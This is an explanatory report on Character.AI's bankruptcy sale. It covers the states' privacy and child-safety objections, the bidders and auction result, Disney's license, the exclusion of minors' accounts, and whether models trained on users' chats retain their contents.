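The states rely on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) for users under 13. It requires a company to get verified parental consent before disclosing a child's personal details. The act applies to services aimed at children and to other services whose operators actually know a user is under 13. Jones wrote that Kentucky has accused Character.AI of collecting these children's data without parental consent, and of using minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model while hiding that it did so.

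These are allegations, and the company could use the law's knowledge requirement to dispute them. If a ten-year-old claimed to be 18, the company might say that it had no way of knowing the child's real age. The chats make that defense harder, because children mention their school year, their teachers and their birthdays. Regulators and courts will probably have to consider more often whether a company "knows" what is in messages that only its software has processed.

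The under-18 exclusion is the company's biggest concession to the states. If it works as described, accounts the company knows belong to children will not be transferred, and the COPPA problem will be limited to children whose ages the company has wrong.

The states asked for a wider exclusion, however. Their objection covers chats that users created "when they were minors", while the company describes its exclusion as covering users who are under 18. Someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 in 2023 is now 19. If the company goes by current age, that person's account counts as an adult's and the old conversations go to the buyer. This could affect many people, since teenagers used the platform heavily before the 2025 restrictions, and the number will grow every month that the company keeps the archive.

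### Consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws

The states also argue that the chatbot service itself appears to violate their laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, broad statutes that attorneys general use against anything from false advertising to hidden fees. Kentucky makes this argument in a lawsuit under the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act. According to a summary by the law firm FKKS, the state alleges that the platform lacks meaningful age checks and effective filters, and so exposes children to sexual content and material about drugs.

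The attorneys general therefore conclude that the platform "cannot be transferred" unless the deal includes the protections that these statutes and companion-chatbot laws demand. Companion-chatbot laws are recent and cover AI systems that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine at least every three hours. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Several other states' chatbot safety laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorneys general say the sale could violate them, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026), an automated news summary.

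The company hopes to close the sale around December 31, so the new owner could have one day before those laws apply.

This argument does not fully support forbidding the sale, because the California and New York laws regulate whoever operates a chatbot and do not prohibit selling one. Once Smirks and Pangs owned the platform, it would have to comply as the operator, and the states could sue it if it did not. The states are right that bankruptcy does not suspend state law. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 959(b), requires a company in Chapter 11 to manage its property according to the law of the state where the property is. But courts have disagreed about how far that duty extends when the company is selling its assets rather than running its business.

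The practical version of the argument is more convincing. Safeguards need people to run them, and most of the company's staff have left. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office, the proposed contract required the buyer to hire only one person, the company's top lawyer. Smirks and Pangs may well intend to hire many more, but a judge who wants working age checks and suicide protocols on January 1 has reason to ask who will run them.

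In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, chief executive Colin Adams answered that safety had remained a priority throughout and that the new owner "is committed to upholding those standards." The company can also point to its 2025 decision to end open-ended chats for minors, which Giella reported it described at the time as more conservative than its peers' practice. That decision is good evidence of what the old management was willing to do, but Adams's assurance about the new owner is weaker because the seller will have no control over the buyer.

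### Complaints about the contract and the bidder

Some of the objection concerns the deal itself more than any particular statute. The states warn that after closing, the buyer could transfer the data to an affiliate or a later owner without notifying users, regulators or the judge. It could also sell the data separately. This is probably the most important practical complaint, because conditions that bind only Smirks and Pangs would have little effect if it could move the archive to a sister company soon after the sale.

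The states also complained that Character.AI had given potential buyers information about its safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not given to the court, the states or users. Sellers routinely show bidders confidential material, and a buyer that discovered such problems only after closing would have a much stronger complaint than the states do. But the judge may have to weigh the circumstances of this sale and its effect on users, and the company's own account of its safety failures seems relevant to that.

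The attorneys general also objected to the bidder's anonymity. The contract named no parent company or investors, and it allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would see. In a November 19 filing, the company called the financial sponsor's identity "commercially sensitive" and argued that publishing it could expose the sponsor's investment strategy and hurt the sponsor's ability to compete in AI, according to Hong. It also said it had withheld only what it thought necessary. The states largely won this point, because the judge later made Character.AI name the sponsor as a condition of approving the opening bid, as Dupré reported.

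The attorneys general were also suspicious of the top lawyer's guaranteed job, because the company had told the court that it had no ties to the bidder. The job offer gives the lawyer a personal interest in this bidder's success, which the court should know about if the lawyer had any part in choosing the bidder. It does not prove an earlier connection, since anyone buying a business with this much legal trouble would want the person who knows the cases.

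### Models trained on the chats

Leaving sensitive chats out of the sale might not keep their contents from the buyer. The company's documentation says that it trains models on users' interactions, and Jones notes that models can retain personal information from their training data, which people can sometimes extract. Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers so that it predicts text better, and deleting the text afterwards does not reverse those changes. Kentucky similarly accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its model.

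The states therefore asked the judge to exclude specific categories of sensitive data and the models trained on them. They cited cases, two of which Jones discusses, in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered companies to destroy models developed with improperly obtained information.

- Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused it of misleading users about its use of face recognition and of keeping photos after people had deactivated their accounts. The 2021 order required it to destroy models and algorithms that it had built using biometric information from users' photos.
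- WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, owned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. The FTC accused the companies of collecting data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The 2022 order required them to destroy specified children's data, as well as any models or algorithms built using personal information collected through Kurbo from children under 13.

The orders show that a US authority has required companies to give up models built with data they should not have had. Kurbo is the closer match because its violation also involved children and parental consent. Both orders have limits as precedents for a bankruptcy judge, though. They were settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed the terms. The FTC was also acting against the companies it accused of the violations, whereas here the models would be taken from a buyer that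 has not trained anything on anyone's chats. Judge Shannon also has only Kentucky's unproven allegations.

In one respect, the states are asking for less than the FTC got, because a model left out of the sale would still exist and Character Technologies would have to decide what to do with it. But the effect on the buyer could be nearly as severe, since the app needs a model to generate its characters' replies. Smirks and Pangs could connect the app to a different model, but users notice when a familiar character starts to sound different.

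The request would be less drastic if the company could tell which models are affected, and apparently it can, at least in part. According to Jones, the states' filings say the company assured the proposed buyer that it had records showing the source of each model's training data, at least in material respects, and the consents and policies that covered it. If those records are good, the judge could exclude some models and allow the sale of others. Otherwise, the company has given the buyer an assurance it cannot support. So far, there is no sign that the company has accepted the request, and its December 2 announcement lists the AI models among the assets that Smirks and Pangs would get.

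### Whether to pause the sale

Jones thinks the judge should examine those records first and pause the sale of the data and models until the court knows how the company built them and whether anyone should be able to buy them at all. He argues that the core of what the company is selling may come from data it had no legal right to collect or use. His most painful example is Sewell Setzer III, whose mother's lawsuit ended in a settlement. It remains unknown whether Setzer's chats are still in the company's dataset or helped to train its models. Jones also wants European data protection authorities to examine any transfer that involves data covered by their law. Their joint board has already named deletion of a model as a possible remedy for unlawful use of personal data.

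The case against a pause is that the company might soon have nothing left to sell. Jones himself says it is understandable that the court would want to get the most for the assets before they lose value. A chatbot platform loses value quickly when its engineers have left and its users are reading about its bankruptcy. The search for a rescuer before the bankruptcy had failed. If Smirks and Pangs withdrew during a long review, creditors would get less, and active users could lose the service.

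Failure would not necessarily protect the chats either. They would still be on the company's servers, with fewer people to secure them, and whoever took over what was left of the business might try to sell the archive separately. Nobody can promise that the data would stay safe without a sale, though opponents of the sale sometimes write as if it would.

The company's warnings about time also deserve some skepticism. The platform drew a backup bidder and a winning bid worth more than three times the opening cash offer, which suggests it won't be worthless by January. The sale could probably wait a few weeks for a check of where the training data came from, particularly if the records are as complete as the company told the buyer. But too few employees remain to answer questions for an open-ended inquiry into every model.

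The states could get most of what Jones wants without winning a pause, because they asked for exclusions that would let the rest of the sale go ahead. But before models trained on sensitive data can be excluded, someone has to identify them, so the request also depends on a review that nobody has publicly said is complete.

### What the states asked the court to do

The main requests were aimed at the Smirks and Pangs deal as it stood in November:

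1. Deny the proposed sale terms.
2. Reject Smirks and Pangs as the stalking horse bidder for the platform.
3. Deny its proposed $350,000 breakup fee.

The fallback requests apply to any sale that the court does allow:

4. Leave out children's chats and other sensitive data.
5. Leave out the AI models trained on the excluded categories of data.
6. Attach conditions that protect the users whose data the buyer receives.

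## The opening bid, the hidden backer and the auction result

On Saturday, November 14, Character Technologies named Smirks and Pangs as the stalking horse bidder for the platform (docket 164). The bidder, which the states asked the judge to reject, had existed for one day.

Investors often set up a new company for a single purchase to protect their other investments from the debts of the business they are buying, so the fact that Smirks and Pangs is new is less suspicious than it looks. But because the company has no record, the court and the users would have to judge it by the record of its owners, and the notice did not name them.

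### The opening offer

Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities, including "cure costs", the overdue bills on any Character.AI contracts the buyer wanted to keep. Rijo counted 55 such contracts in the notice. The assets included nearly everything Disney had left behind: the website and apps, the brand, nine patents, all the AI models, and users' account information and chats. They also included advertising and analytics data and the accounts through which Character.AI earns money from third-party ads.

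The breakup fee was $350,000, or 3.5% of Smirks and Pangs's $10 million cash price. Disney's $700,000 fee was the same percentage of its $20 million. If a rival won the platform, the fee would come out of the money it paid. A rival therefore had to offer more than $10.35 million before creditors gained anything.

The states wanted the judge to refuse this fee. The company was a day old and had little visible work to justify it, though its backers had probably looked at Character.AI for some time before registering the new company.

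Character Technologies did not attach the contract to the Saturday notice, and filed the signed 60-page version on Monday, November 16. Objections to the choice of bidder were due two days later, at 9 p.m. on Wednesday. Under the bidding rules, the choice would take effect without a hearing if nobody objected by then.

The contract set a $1 million deposit, due the same Wednesday, and a closing deadline of December 31. It lacked the limits on data use that the states wanted. Rijo found two small clues in it about who was behind the bid. Someone named Kai McPheeters had signed for Smirks and Pangs as "Authorized Signatory", and the law firm Cooley LLP was to receive copies of the buyer's legal notices.

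### The request to keep the backer secret

On November 19, the day after that deadline, Character Technologies asked the court for permission to keep the bidder's financial sponsor confidential, to protect the sponsor's AI investment strategy. According to Hong, the company acknowledged in the filing that "transparency and public scrutiny are key elements of the bankruptcy process".

The request had some legal basis. Bankruptcy filings are public by default, but section 107 of the Bankruptcy Code requires judges to protect confidential commercial information when a party asks. Secrecy also had a practical purpose unrelated to AI strategy. Rivals who know which fund they are bidding against can estimate how much it can pay, and a fund that expects this might stay out of the auction, which would hurt creditors.

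The case against keeping the bidder's owner secret was stronger here than in most sales. The states already doubted the company's statement that it had no ties to the bidder, and nobody outside the deal could check it without knowing who the owner was. The assets also included millions of people's private conversations, so the buyer's identity mattered to many people who were not creditors and had no part in the negotiations.

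In the week of November 23, Judge Shannon required the company to disclose its backer as a condition of approving the opening bid. The company identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, Dupré reported on November 27.

The states thus got the name but not the rejection they had asked for. Press reports give neither the judge's reasons nor a separate ruling on the $350,000 fee. Judges usually rule on the fee when they approve the bidder, so he probably allowed it, perhaps with changes. The fee has mattered less since the auction because Smirks and Pangs won and so is not owed compensation for losing. It could still become payable if the judge rejects the deal and the platform goes to the backup bidder, depending on which events trigger payment under the contract.

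The disclosure came too late to help competing bidders much. Their offers were due at noon on Tuesday, November 24, so they had at most a day or so to learn who they were bidding against before making a first bid, and another week before the auction.

### Octave Advisors and its fund

The News International identified the backer more precisely as Octave Fund I LLC. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) described it as a venture fund that is managed by Octave Advisors and owns all of Smirks and Pangs. The article appeared on Paktechstan, a small technology news site, but its description fits the other two reports. Octave Advisors makes the decisions, the fund provides the money, and Smirks and Pangs would hold the platform.

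That shows who controls the buyer, but not whose money it is. A fund normally invests for other people and institutions, and none of these reports names any of this fund's investors. Naming the fund therefore does not settle the states' complaint about undisclosed foreign investors, who could have put money into the fund itself.

It is also unclear who would run Character.AI from day to day. The platform needs people who can keep the models working, moderate characters and respond when a user writes about suicide, and an investment firm would ordinarily have to hire them. One hint about Octave's plans is the company's argument that disclosure could hurt the sponsor's ability to compete in AI. If that is true, the sponsor presumably has other AI investments or intends to make some. Users might reasonably want to know whether their chats would stay with Character.AI or also help train another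 company's models.

Some coverage still treated the buyer as anonymous after the company had named its backer. *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) called Smirks and Pangs a "mystery company" on December 3, six days after Dupré's article. The company's announcement of the auction result may have contributed, since it named Smirks and Pangs but not Octave.

### The auction result

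The auction took place on December 1, and Character Technologies announced the winners the next day. The company gave only a total for the platform, "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International reported the cash figure of $24.7 million, and Faisal reported the size of the backup bid.

| Bidder | What it bid for | Opening offer | Final offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
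| Smirks and Pangs | The platform | $10 million in cash plus certain liabilities | $24.7 million in cash plus non-cash items, over $32 million in total | Winner, if the court approves |
| Immersive Holdings | The platform | Not public | $22.5 million plus non-cash items | Backup bidder |
| Disney | A technology licence and certain legal claims | $20 million | $20 million | Winner, if the court approves |

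The cash price of the platform rose by $14.7 million, or 147%. Comparing the $32 million total with the opening $10 million in cash would overstate the increase, at more than 220%, because the opening offer also included liabilities. Nobody has published a value for those liabilities.

At least $7.3 million of the total is not cash, and neither the company's announcement nor the press reports explain what it consists of. Much of it could be liabilities that Smirks and Pangs would take over, as in its opening offer. The deal now includes 58 contracts, up from 55. The News International says they cover servers and AI infrastructure, and such contracts can carry large unpaid bills. A winning stalking horse bidder sometimes also counts its unused breakup fee toward its price, but here that would account for only $350,000. The non-cash portion could also include a stake in the new business.

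The difference matters to creditors. If Smirks and Pangs pays an overdue server bill, the supplier gets its money, and the other creditors benefit only from having one fewer claim on the remaining cash. A stake in a chatbot company with a long history of losses would be worth much less than its stated value to a creditor who wanted to be paid now. The $24.7 million is therefore the safer number.

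Immersive Holdings finished $2.2 million behind in cash. The total value of its bid is not public, so the overall gap could be wider or narrower. Its backup offer makes it easier for the judge to insist on privacy conditions. If Smirks and Pangs refused them, Immersive would be entitled to buy the platform for about 9% less cash. But Immersive might refuse them too, and the reports do not identify its owner or describe its plans for the chats. The states, which spent two weeks trying to learn who was behind one bidder, might have to do the same for Immersive.

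### Why the price rose

The result was surprisingly good for a business that had looked unsellable. The search before the bankruptcy had produced only one proposal, which was unusable. Less than two months after the filing, two bidders were each offering more than $22 million in cash, even though the platform had lost most of its staff in the meantime.

The most likely explanation is that the bankruptcy would remove much of the legal risk that deterred earlier candidates. Under the contract Rijo described, the sale depends on a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before closing. A buyer in 2025 would have had to worry about liability for teenagers' past conversations on the platform. If the judge agrees, Smirks and Pangs would be responsible only for what happens after it takes over, and part of its bid is in effect payment for that protection.

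Competition must have helped too. Smirks and Pangs had been ready to buy the platform for $10 million in cash, and it more than doubled its offer when it faced another bidder. The states had asked the judge to refuse the company as the opening bidder. Refusing might have done no harm, since Immersive was evidently interested, but the judge could not have known that in the week he decided. Without an opening bid, he would have risked an auction with no buyer for the platform.

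The price rose even though, according to the company, the buyer will no longer get the minors' accounts. Those accounts may have been worth little to bidders, since their owners could no longer hold open-ended chats and the data carried legal risk. But it is not clear whether the parties agreed to exclude the accounts before the final bids. If they agreed afterwards, the price would be weaker evidence of what the accounts were worth.

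### What Disney gets

Disney won its package at its opening price, which suggests that nobody made a competing offer. A little over a year earlier, in September 2025, Disney had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter for using its characters without permission, and Character.AI removed them from its search results, according to Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026).

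The license gives Disney the code for the chatbot's training, safety and serving systems, along with nine patents, according to October court filings described in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (Rijo, 2026). It does not cover the app, the brand, user data, chats or finished models, which matches what the company told the US Trustee.

Disney's license is non-exclusive, so it doesn't stop others from using the technology. The Smirks and Pangs asset list also includes nine patents. These are presumably the same nine, so Smirks and Pangs would own them and Disney could use them.

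Without the finished models, Disney avoids most of the problem the states raised about models that may have retained parts of users' conversations. Training code contains instructions for building a model, but not normally the text the model learned from. Safety systems are a little less clear, because the filters that detect messages about self-harm are often trained models. If any of Character.AI's filters learned from real chats, someone has to decide whether they count as safety code or finished models.

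Disney's larger expense is the staff. The term sheet it signed on September 18 puts the pay and retention of about 65 employees at around $180 million over three years, nine times what the company gets for the license. The term sheet lists their combined pay as about $60 million a year, which Rijo worked out at roughly $923,000 each, and includes a further $30 million retention pool for those who stay. Three years of pay plus the pool would total $210 million, so the $180 million estimate may be based on some people leaving.

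None of this money goes to the company or its creditors. Disney did not need the court's permission to hire the employees, because they are free to change jobs and a bankrupt company cannot sell them. But their departure made the license less attractive to other bidders, who would have had to offer at least $21.7 million for code written by people who already worked for Disney. Creditors could complain that Disney paid the employees directly for the most valuable part of the business, which lowered the price of the rest.

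The proposed sale order would probably prevent them from suing over it. *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (Rijo, 2026) describes a release in which the company gives up its claims against Disney and the staff it hired, going back to "the beginning of time". Such claims can be an asset in a bankruptcy, because the debtor can sometimes sue to recover property it transferred for too little before filing. The release would prevent such suits. The order would also approve the license and the September agreements as "a single, interrelated, and integrated transaction" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*), which makes it harder to accept the license and challenge the rest.

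In October, the states complained that the draft notice to creditors did not mention the release or the proposed injunction against claims by litigants and government authorities. Partly in response, the company filed a new version on October 30 that listed ten of the protections Disney would receive.

*Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) summarizes a *Wired* report that Disney had asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could acquire the technology without the lawsuits. The two companies signed their first agreements 24 days before the filing, which is consistent with the report. However, Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and had failed to find a buyer for the whole business, so it might have ended up in bankruptcy anyway.

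Disney agreed to provide transition services using staff it had hired from Character.AI, including the former chief executive, Karandeep Singh Anand, according to Tech Times UK. Smirks and Pangs would need either a similar arrangement after closing or a new team.

### How much cash the sales would raise

The two winning bids total $44.7 million in cash, or more than $52 million with the non-cash items. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, so the cash is about 4.5% of that valuation.

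Disney paid $7.5 million of its $20 million before the bankruptcy, according to a declaration by the company's banker that Rijo found. That leaves $12.5 million from Disney and $24.7 million from Smirks and Pangs, including any deposit Smirks and Pangs has already paid, for a total of $37.2 million in cash from the sales after the filing.

The company also had about $59.4 million in cash when it filed. If it kept losing $8 million to $9 million a month until the end of December, it would use $21 million to $24 million of that. Adding the sale money would leave it with around $75 million. This very rough estimate ignores lawyers' and bankers' fees, which can be high even in a short case, but it may also overstate the losses, because most of the payroll has moved to Disney.

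The company put its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, according to Tech Times UK. At the low end, creditors could be paid in full, and any money left over would go to shareholders. At the high end, creditors would still be owed a good deal, and claims from lawsuits could add to the total.

The final figure affects how the judge might weigh privacy against price. Character Technologies can argue that every restriction on the data takes money from its creditors. That argument is persuasive if creditors face large losses, but much less so if they are close to full payment and the restriction would mainly cost the company's investors.

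## What the sale terms do with users' chats

If the judge approves the deal as Character Technologies describes it, Smirks and Pangs will get adults' accounts, including their chats, but not the accounts of users under 18. Character Technologies has not announced that any data will be deleted, and it has not pointed to a term that limits what the buyer can do with adults' chats.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, published on December 2, the company objected to "some public reports" and said the deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said user information was being transferred so that people could keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories "without interruption".

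This is a plausible description of the buyer, since a data broker would have little use for an app, a brand and dozens of service contracts. It is a weaker reason for moving the whole archive, because it applies only to people who still use the app. Smalley reported the US Trustee's figure of 12 million active users a month, while the company counted about 163 million current and past users. Some of the 163 million must have deleted their accounts, and others will come back, but most of the people in the archive probably have no service to interrupt. The parties could have agreed to lock dormant accounts until their owners next logged in, but the company has given no sign that they considered it.

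### When the under-18 exclusion appeared

The under-18 exclusion seems to have been added late. According to Rijo, the contract template the company filed on November 5 had no terms on handling users' data. The asset schedule of November 14 included users' account information and chat content, and Rijo mentioned no exception for minors in describing it.

The agreement that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 included new passages about minors and age checks. Rijo described these as representations, or statements of fact that one party to a contract makes to the other. A statement about how the company has treated minors does not keep their accounts out of a sale, and people following the case evidently saw no exclusion in the contract. The California Attorney General's Office still described minors' chats as part of the sale on November 24, as did Hong on November 30, the day before the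 auction.

The parties therefore most likely agreed on the exclusion between November 16 and December 2, either in an amendment or in the final contract after the auction. They had reserved the right to change the agreement "in any respect". The exclusion could instead be in the proposed sale order, but the company said it applies "under the terms of the transaction", which sounds more like a reference to the contract.

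The company has not said who asked for it. The states had objected to the sale of children's chats and may have negotiated this concession. Thomson or the US Trustee could equally have pressed for it, or the buyer may not have wanted the legal risk.

If the exclusion is only in the contract, the company and the buyer can agree to waive it, and a parent who discovers in 2027 that the buyer has her son's chats would normally have no right to enforce it. If the judge also writes it into the sale order, anyone who ignores it will be disobeying a court.

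The News International reported on December 3 that the deal covers 21 million user accounts. That matches the states' November count of US accounts, which included 2.1 million registered minors. Without them, the count would be about 19 million.

### How the company decides who is under 18

For most of its history, Character.AI relied mainly on the birth date users entered at sign-up to determine their age. Its minimum age is 13, or 16 in the UK and the European Economic Area, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. In October, Rijo reported that 2.1 million US accounts were declared as under 18. That is about 10% of the US total, which seems low for a platform so popular with teenagers, so many of them presumably gave a false age.

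The company announced a stricter approach in October 2025, along with a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). To enforce the ban, it needed age assurance, meaning ways to estimate or check someone's age. According to Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI* (2025), a reposted news report, the company combined its own models with an outside firm's checks and signals from users' other accounts, and let users challenge the result. The technology would look for signs that users were under 18 in their conversations and behavior on the platform, and in connected social media accounts, according to aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*.

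Such a system can catch a child who lied about their age at sign-up, because children mention things like homework in their chats. It will also mistake some adults for teenagers and some teenagers for adults, and the sale makes both errors more serious. Until now, an adult mistaken for a teenager lost open-ended chat until they proved their age. When the sale closes, that adult could lose the account and everything in it. If the software mistakes a teenager for an adult, the new owner gets the teenager's chats.

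The new age checks have a bigger gap, which is that they miss people who left the platform early. Someone who gave a false age in 2023 and quit in 2024 left before the checks began. The company could run its models over old chats to find such users, but it has not said that it has done so or plans to. It also has few employees left to do this.

### Who the exclusion would cover

A 15-year-old who gave her real birth date is the easiest case, since her account should be excluded from the sale. After the 2025 ban, teenagers could still read their old conversations, aggregoctt noted, and use other features such as Stories, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's Office. If Smirks and Pangs owns the app in January but not her account, she presumably won't be able to log in and will lose that access. The promise of uninterrupted access in effect covers only adults, and the company's announcement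 had no advice for teenagers who want to save their old chats first.

Any characters she published are harder to deal with, because adults may have been talking to them for years. According to ConductAtlas, the privacy policy lets the company keep a published character active even after its creator deletes their account. The text she wrote to define the character looks like data associated with her account, but removing it would stop the character from working for everyone else. The company has not said whether it will remove the text.

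Suppose a 15-year-old claimed to be 22. His chats go to the buyer if the company relies only on declared age, but not if it also uses its own age estimates and its software flagged him as a probable child. The second approach would be much easier to defend. Colorado's privacy law, for example, imposes special duties on platforms that know a user is a minor or willfully disregard that fact. A company whose own software had flagged him would struggle to claim that it had no reason to think he was a minor.

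Adults with chats from childhood, such as a 19-year-old who used the platform at 16, may be the largest of the three groups, and the company's wording of the exclusion probably wouldn't cover them. The company could fix this fairly cheaply for people who gave their true birth dates. Chat systems normally record the time of each message, so a simple program could leave out every message from before she turned 18. Her characters would then lose access to the first part of the conversation. The company could let her choose, since she might mind that.

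The number of accounts the buyer receives also depends on the cutoff date for checking ages, which the company has not announced. If the ages of the 2.1 million registered minors were spread evenly from 13 to 17, about 35,000 of them would turn 18 every month. The buyer would then receive roughly 90,000 more US accounts if ages were checked at closing on December 31 rather than on the October 12 filing date. The real ages are unlikely to be spread so evenly, so this figure is only a rough guide.

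### What happens to the chats left behind

Assets the buyer does not take normally stay with the debtor, so Character Technologies would keep the minors' chats after closing unless it deleted them or the judge ordered otherwise. By then it would have no product and hardly any staff, and its main work would be paying creditors. It has not said what it plans to do with the excluded data.

Storage could be an immediate problem. The contracts that Smirks and Pangs would take over include servers, so the minors' chats may now be on machines that the buyer will control in January. Character.AI would have to move the chats before closing or let the buyer host them for a while, in which case the exclusion would partly depend on the buyer choosing not to look at them.

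Deleting all the chats immediately would probably be safest for most of the children, but it would also destroy evidence. Kentucky and Pennsylvania have sued the company, and parties to a lawsuit must preserve relevant material. Kentucky's case concerns what chatbots told minors, which the state would find hard to prove without the conversations. Families who have not yet sued may need them too.

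Keeping the chats indefinitely would be no better, because federal children's privacy rules require companies to delete the data of children under 13 once they no longer need it, and a company with almost no staff would struggle to keep hackers out. As a compromise, the company could put the minors' chats in separate encrypted storage, open them only under a court order, and set a date for deleting them once the litigation is over. That would cost money, but the company should have tens of millions of dollars after the sales.

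The Bankruptcy Code has a procedure for disposing of patient records, but it does not cover Character.AI's chats, even those between teenagers and therapist characters, because the company is not a health care business. Under section 351, a bankrupt hospital or clinic that cannot afford to store its patient records must try to notify the patients and wait a year before destroying any records nobody has claimed.

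### What would bind the buyer on adults' chats

Rijo found that the agreement signed in November contains no commitment by Smirks and Pangs about privacy or safety after closing. The promises on those subjects come from the seller, Character Technologies, which makes representations to the buyer about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with the state attorneys general. A buyer usually wants such representations so that it can back out or claim compensation if they turn out to be false. These expire at closing, so the buyer could not rely on them afterwards, and users could not rely on them at any point.

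The agreement also depends on the judge's order, which must approve the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and must not impose obligations on the buyer that it has not accepted. The first condition would make it hard for a user to argue later that the company should have asked permission.

Under the second condition, Smirks and Pangs could withdraw from the sale if the judge adds privacy rules, though the backup bid has weakened that threat. The judge can still add them, because two companies cannot limit a court's powers by contract. The parties may have changed these conditions since November, as they did the price.

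In the December 2 announcement, the company also described Smirks and Pangs as "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI. Like Adams's assurance about safety, this description comes from the seller, but it has some value because regulators can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

A firm promise to follow the existing privacy policy would be better, though it would still let the buyer do a lot with users' chats. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the August 2025 version allowed the company to train AI models on chats and voice recordings. Smirks and Pangs could continue this training, and train new models too, without changing the policy.

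The advertising permissions are also broad. According to the same summary, the company is allowed to use people's information for tailored advertising, draw conclusions about their preferences, and disclose data to advertising and analytics firms. The company said in October that it did not share the content of chats for advertising, but that assurance may not cover such conclusions, for example that someone is lonely or trying to lose weight.

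The summary is a weak source for details. Software wrote it, no person checked it, and ConductAtlas has withdrawn clauses it once quoted because they matched none of its saved copies of the policy. The summary is more reliable on the kinds of use the policy allows, most of which are ordinary for a free app.

The existing privacy policy would help users most against resale, because it contains the sentence the states quoted about not selling personal information for money. But a company can rewrite its privacy policy, so a court order that only required the buyer to adopt the current one might protect users for just a few months. For the protection to last longer, the order would have to cover later versions of the policy and later owners of the data.

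### Deleting an account or opting out before closing

Users who do not want their chats to go to the buyer can delete their accounts now. According to Digital Trends' 2025 instructions, the option is in the settings, under "Account" and then "Manage account & Data", and the user confirms with a password. Deletion is permanent, so users who want a copy of their chats need to export them first. *Character.AI Chat Auction* (Reyes, 2026), a guide published six days before the auction, covers both steps.

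People who can no longer log in can request deletion through the company's support site or by email, but this may take too long. California law gives a company 45 days to respond to such a request, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives it a month. The company could therefore lawfully wait until January, after the planned closing, to answer a request made on December 6. By then, Smirks and Pangs could have the chats without having received the request. Anyone who can still log in is safer using the button in the app.

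Even after a successful deletion, published characters can stay up, and a company sometimes has to keep deleted chats as evidence. In 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might matter in a copyright case. Character Technologies has not said whether any of the lawsuits against it affect deletions.

Opting out does less than deleting. US users can opt out of targeted advertising and of the sale or sharing of their personal information, but DeleteMe, a company that sells data-removal services, warns that the choice applies only to the device and browser they use to make it. Opting out probably would not keep their chats out of this deal either, because state privacy laws have exceptions for business transfers.

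Only users in the UK and the EEA can opt out of AI training, so an American who wants to keep using Character.AI has no simple way to stop the next owner from training on their conversations. Even when users opt out, the company may still use their data to improve the service in other ways, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*.

Judging by the company's and the states' user counts, most affected users live outside the United States. Europeans have the strongest rights among them. Under the GDPR, they can ask to have their data erased and can object to some uses of it, and a new owner generally must tell them within a month that it has their data and how it plans to use it. The bankruptcy court's order would not cancel these rights, but European regulators might struggle to enforce them against a small Delaware company with no office in Europe. In countries without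 a similar law, users may have little recourse beyond using the delete button.

### What remains in the AI models

The sale excludes minors' accounts and "associated data", but Smirks and Pangs would get the AI models. In the training disclosure Jones cites, Character Technologies acknowledges that the data it processes and filters may contain personal information, and it has not said that it left out minors' chats. A 15-year-old's conversations could therefore stay with Character Technologies while the buyer gets a model trained on them.

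*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of chatbot developers' privacy policies, found that every developer it examined trained on users' chats by default and that some offered no way to opt out. Excluding chats from a sale would raise the same problem at almost any of them as at Character.AI.

Most of what a model learns from a single conversation is general, such as how a teenager tends to complain about a teacher, and nobody could recover the conversation from that. But models also memorize some passages and can reproduce them word for word when someone types the right opening. Researchers have extracted names, phone numbers and long stretches of text from language models this way. Larger models memorize more, and models are much more likely to memorize a passage that appears many times in the training data.

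Repetition could be a particular problem with chat logs. Each time a character replies, the software usually gives the model the earlier messages again. If the company turned these inputs into training examples without removing the overlap, a single confession could appear in the data dozens of times. The company has not published enough about its methods for outsiders to tell whether it did this.

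Filters reduce the risk, but they work better on details with a recognizable format, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They are more likely to miss a sentence like "My stepdad coaches the swim team at my school," which could identify a child to anyone in the same town.

To reliably remove a conversation's influence, the company would have to retrain the model without that conversation. The amount of work depends on how the company built the model. If it fine-tuned an existing model on chats, it could go back to the original model and repeat only the fine-tuning. It would need good records of which chats went into which model, and engineers to do the work.

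Cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, adjust a finished model so that it stops producing certain material, but the material often remains in the model. Researchers have repeatedly got models to reproduce supposedly removed information after a small amount of further training. Smirks and Pangs would probably train the models further anyway, so a test on the day of closing would be poor evidence of what the models will produce a year later.

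Jones also objects, separately from the privacy complaint, that the company would keep the commercial benefit of having used the chats even after deleting them. A model that has only become more engaging by learning from millions of teenagers might not expose any of them, but its owner would still profit from data that the company may have had no right to use. Unlearning might help prevent a model from invading a child's privacy by reciting their messages, but it would do little about that profit.

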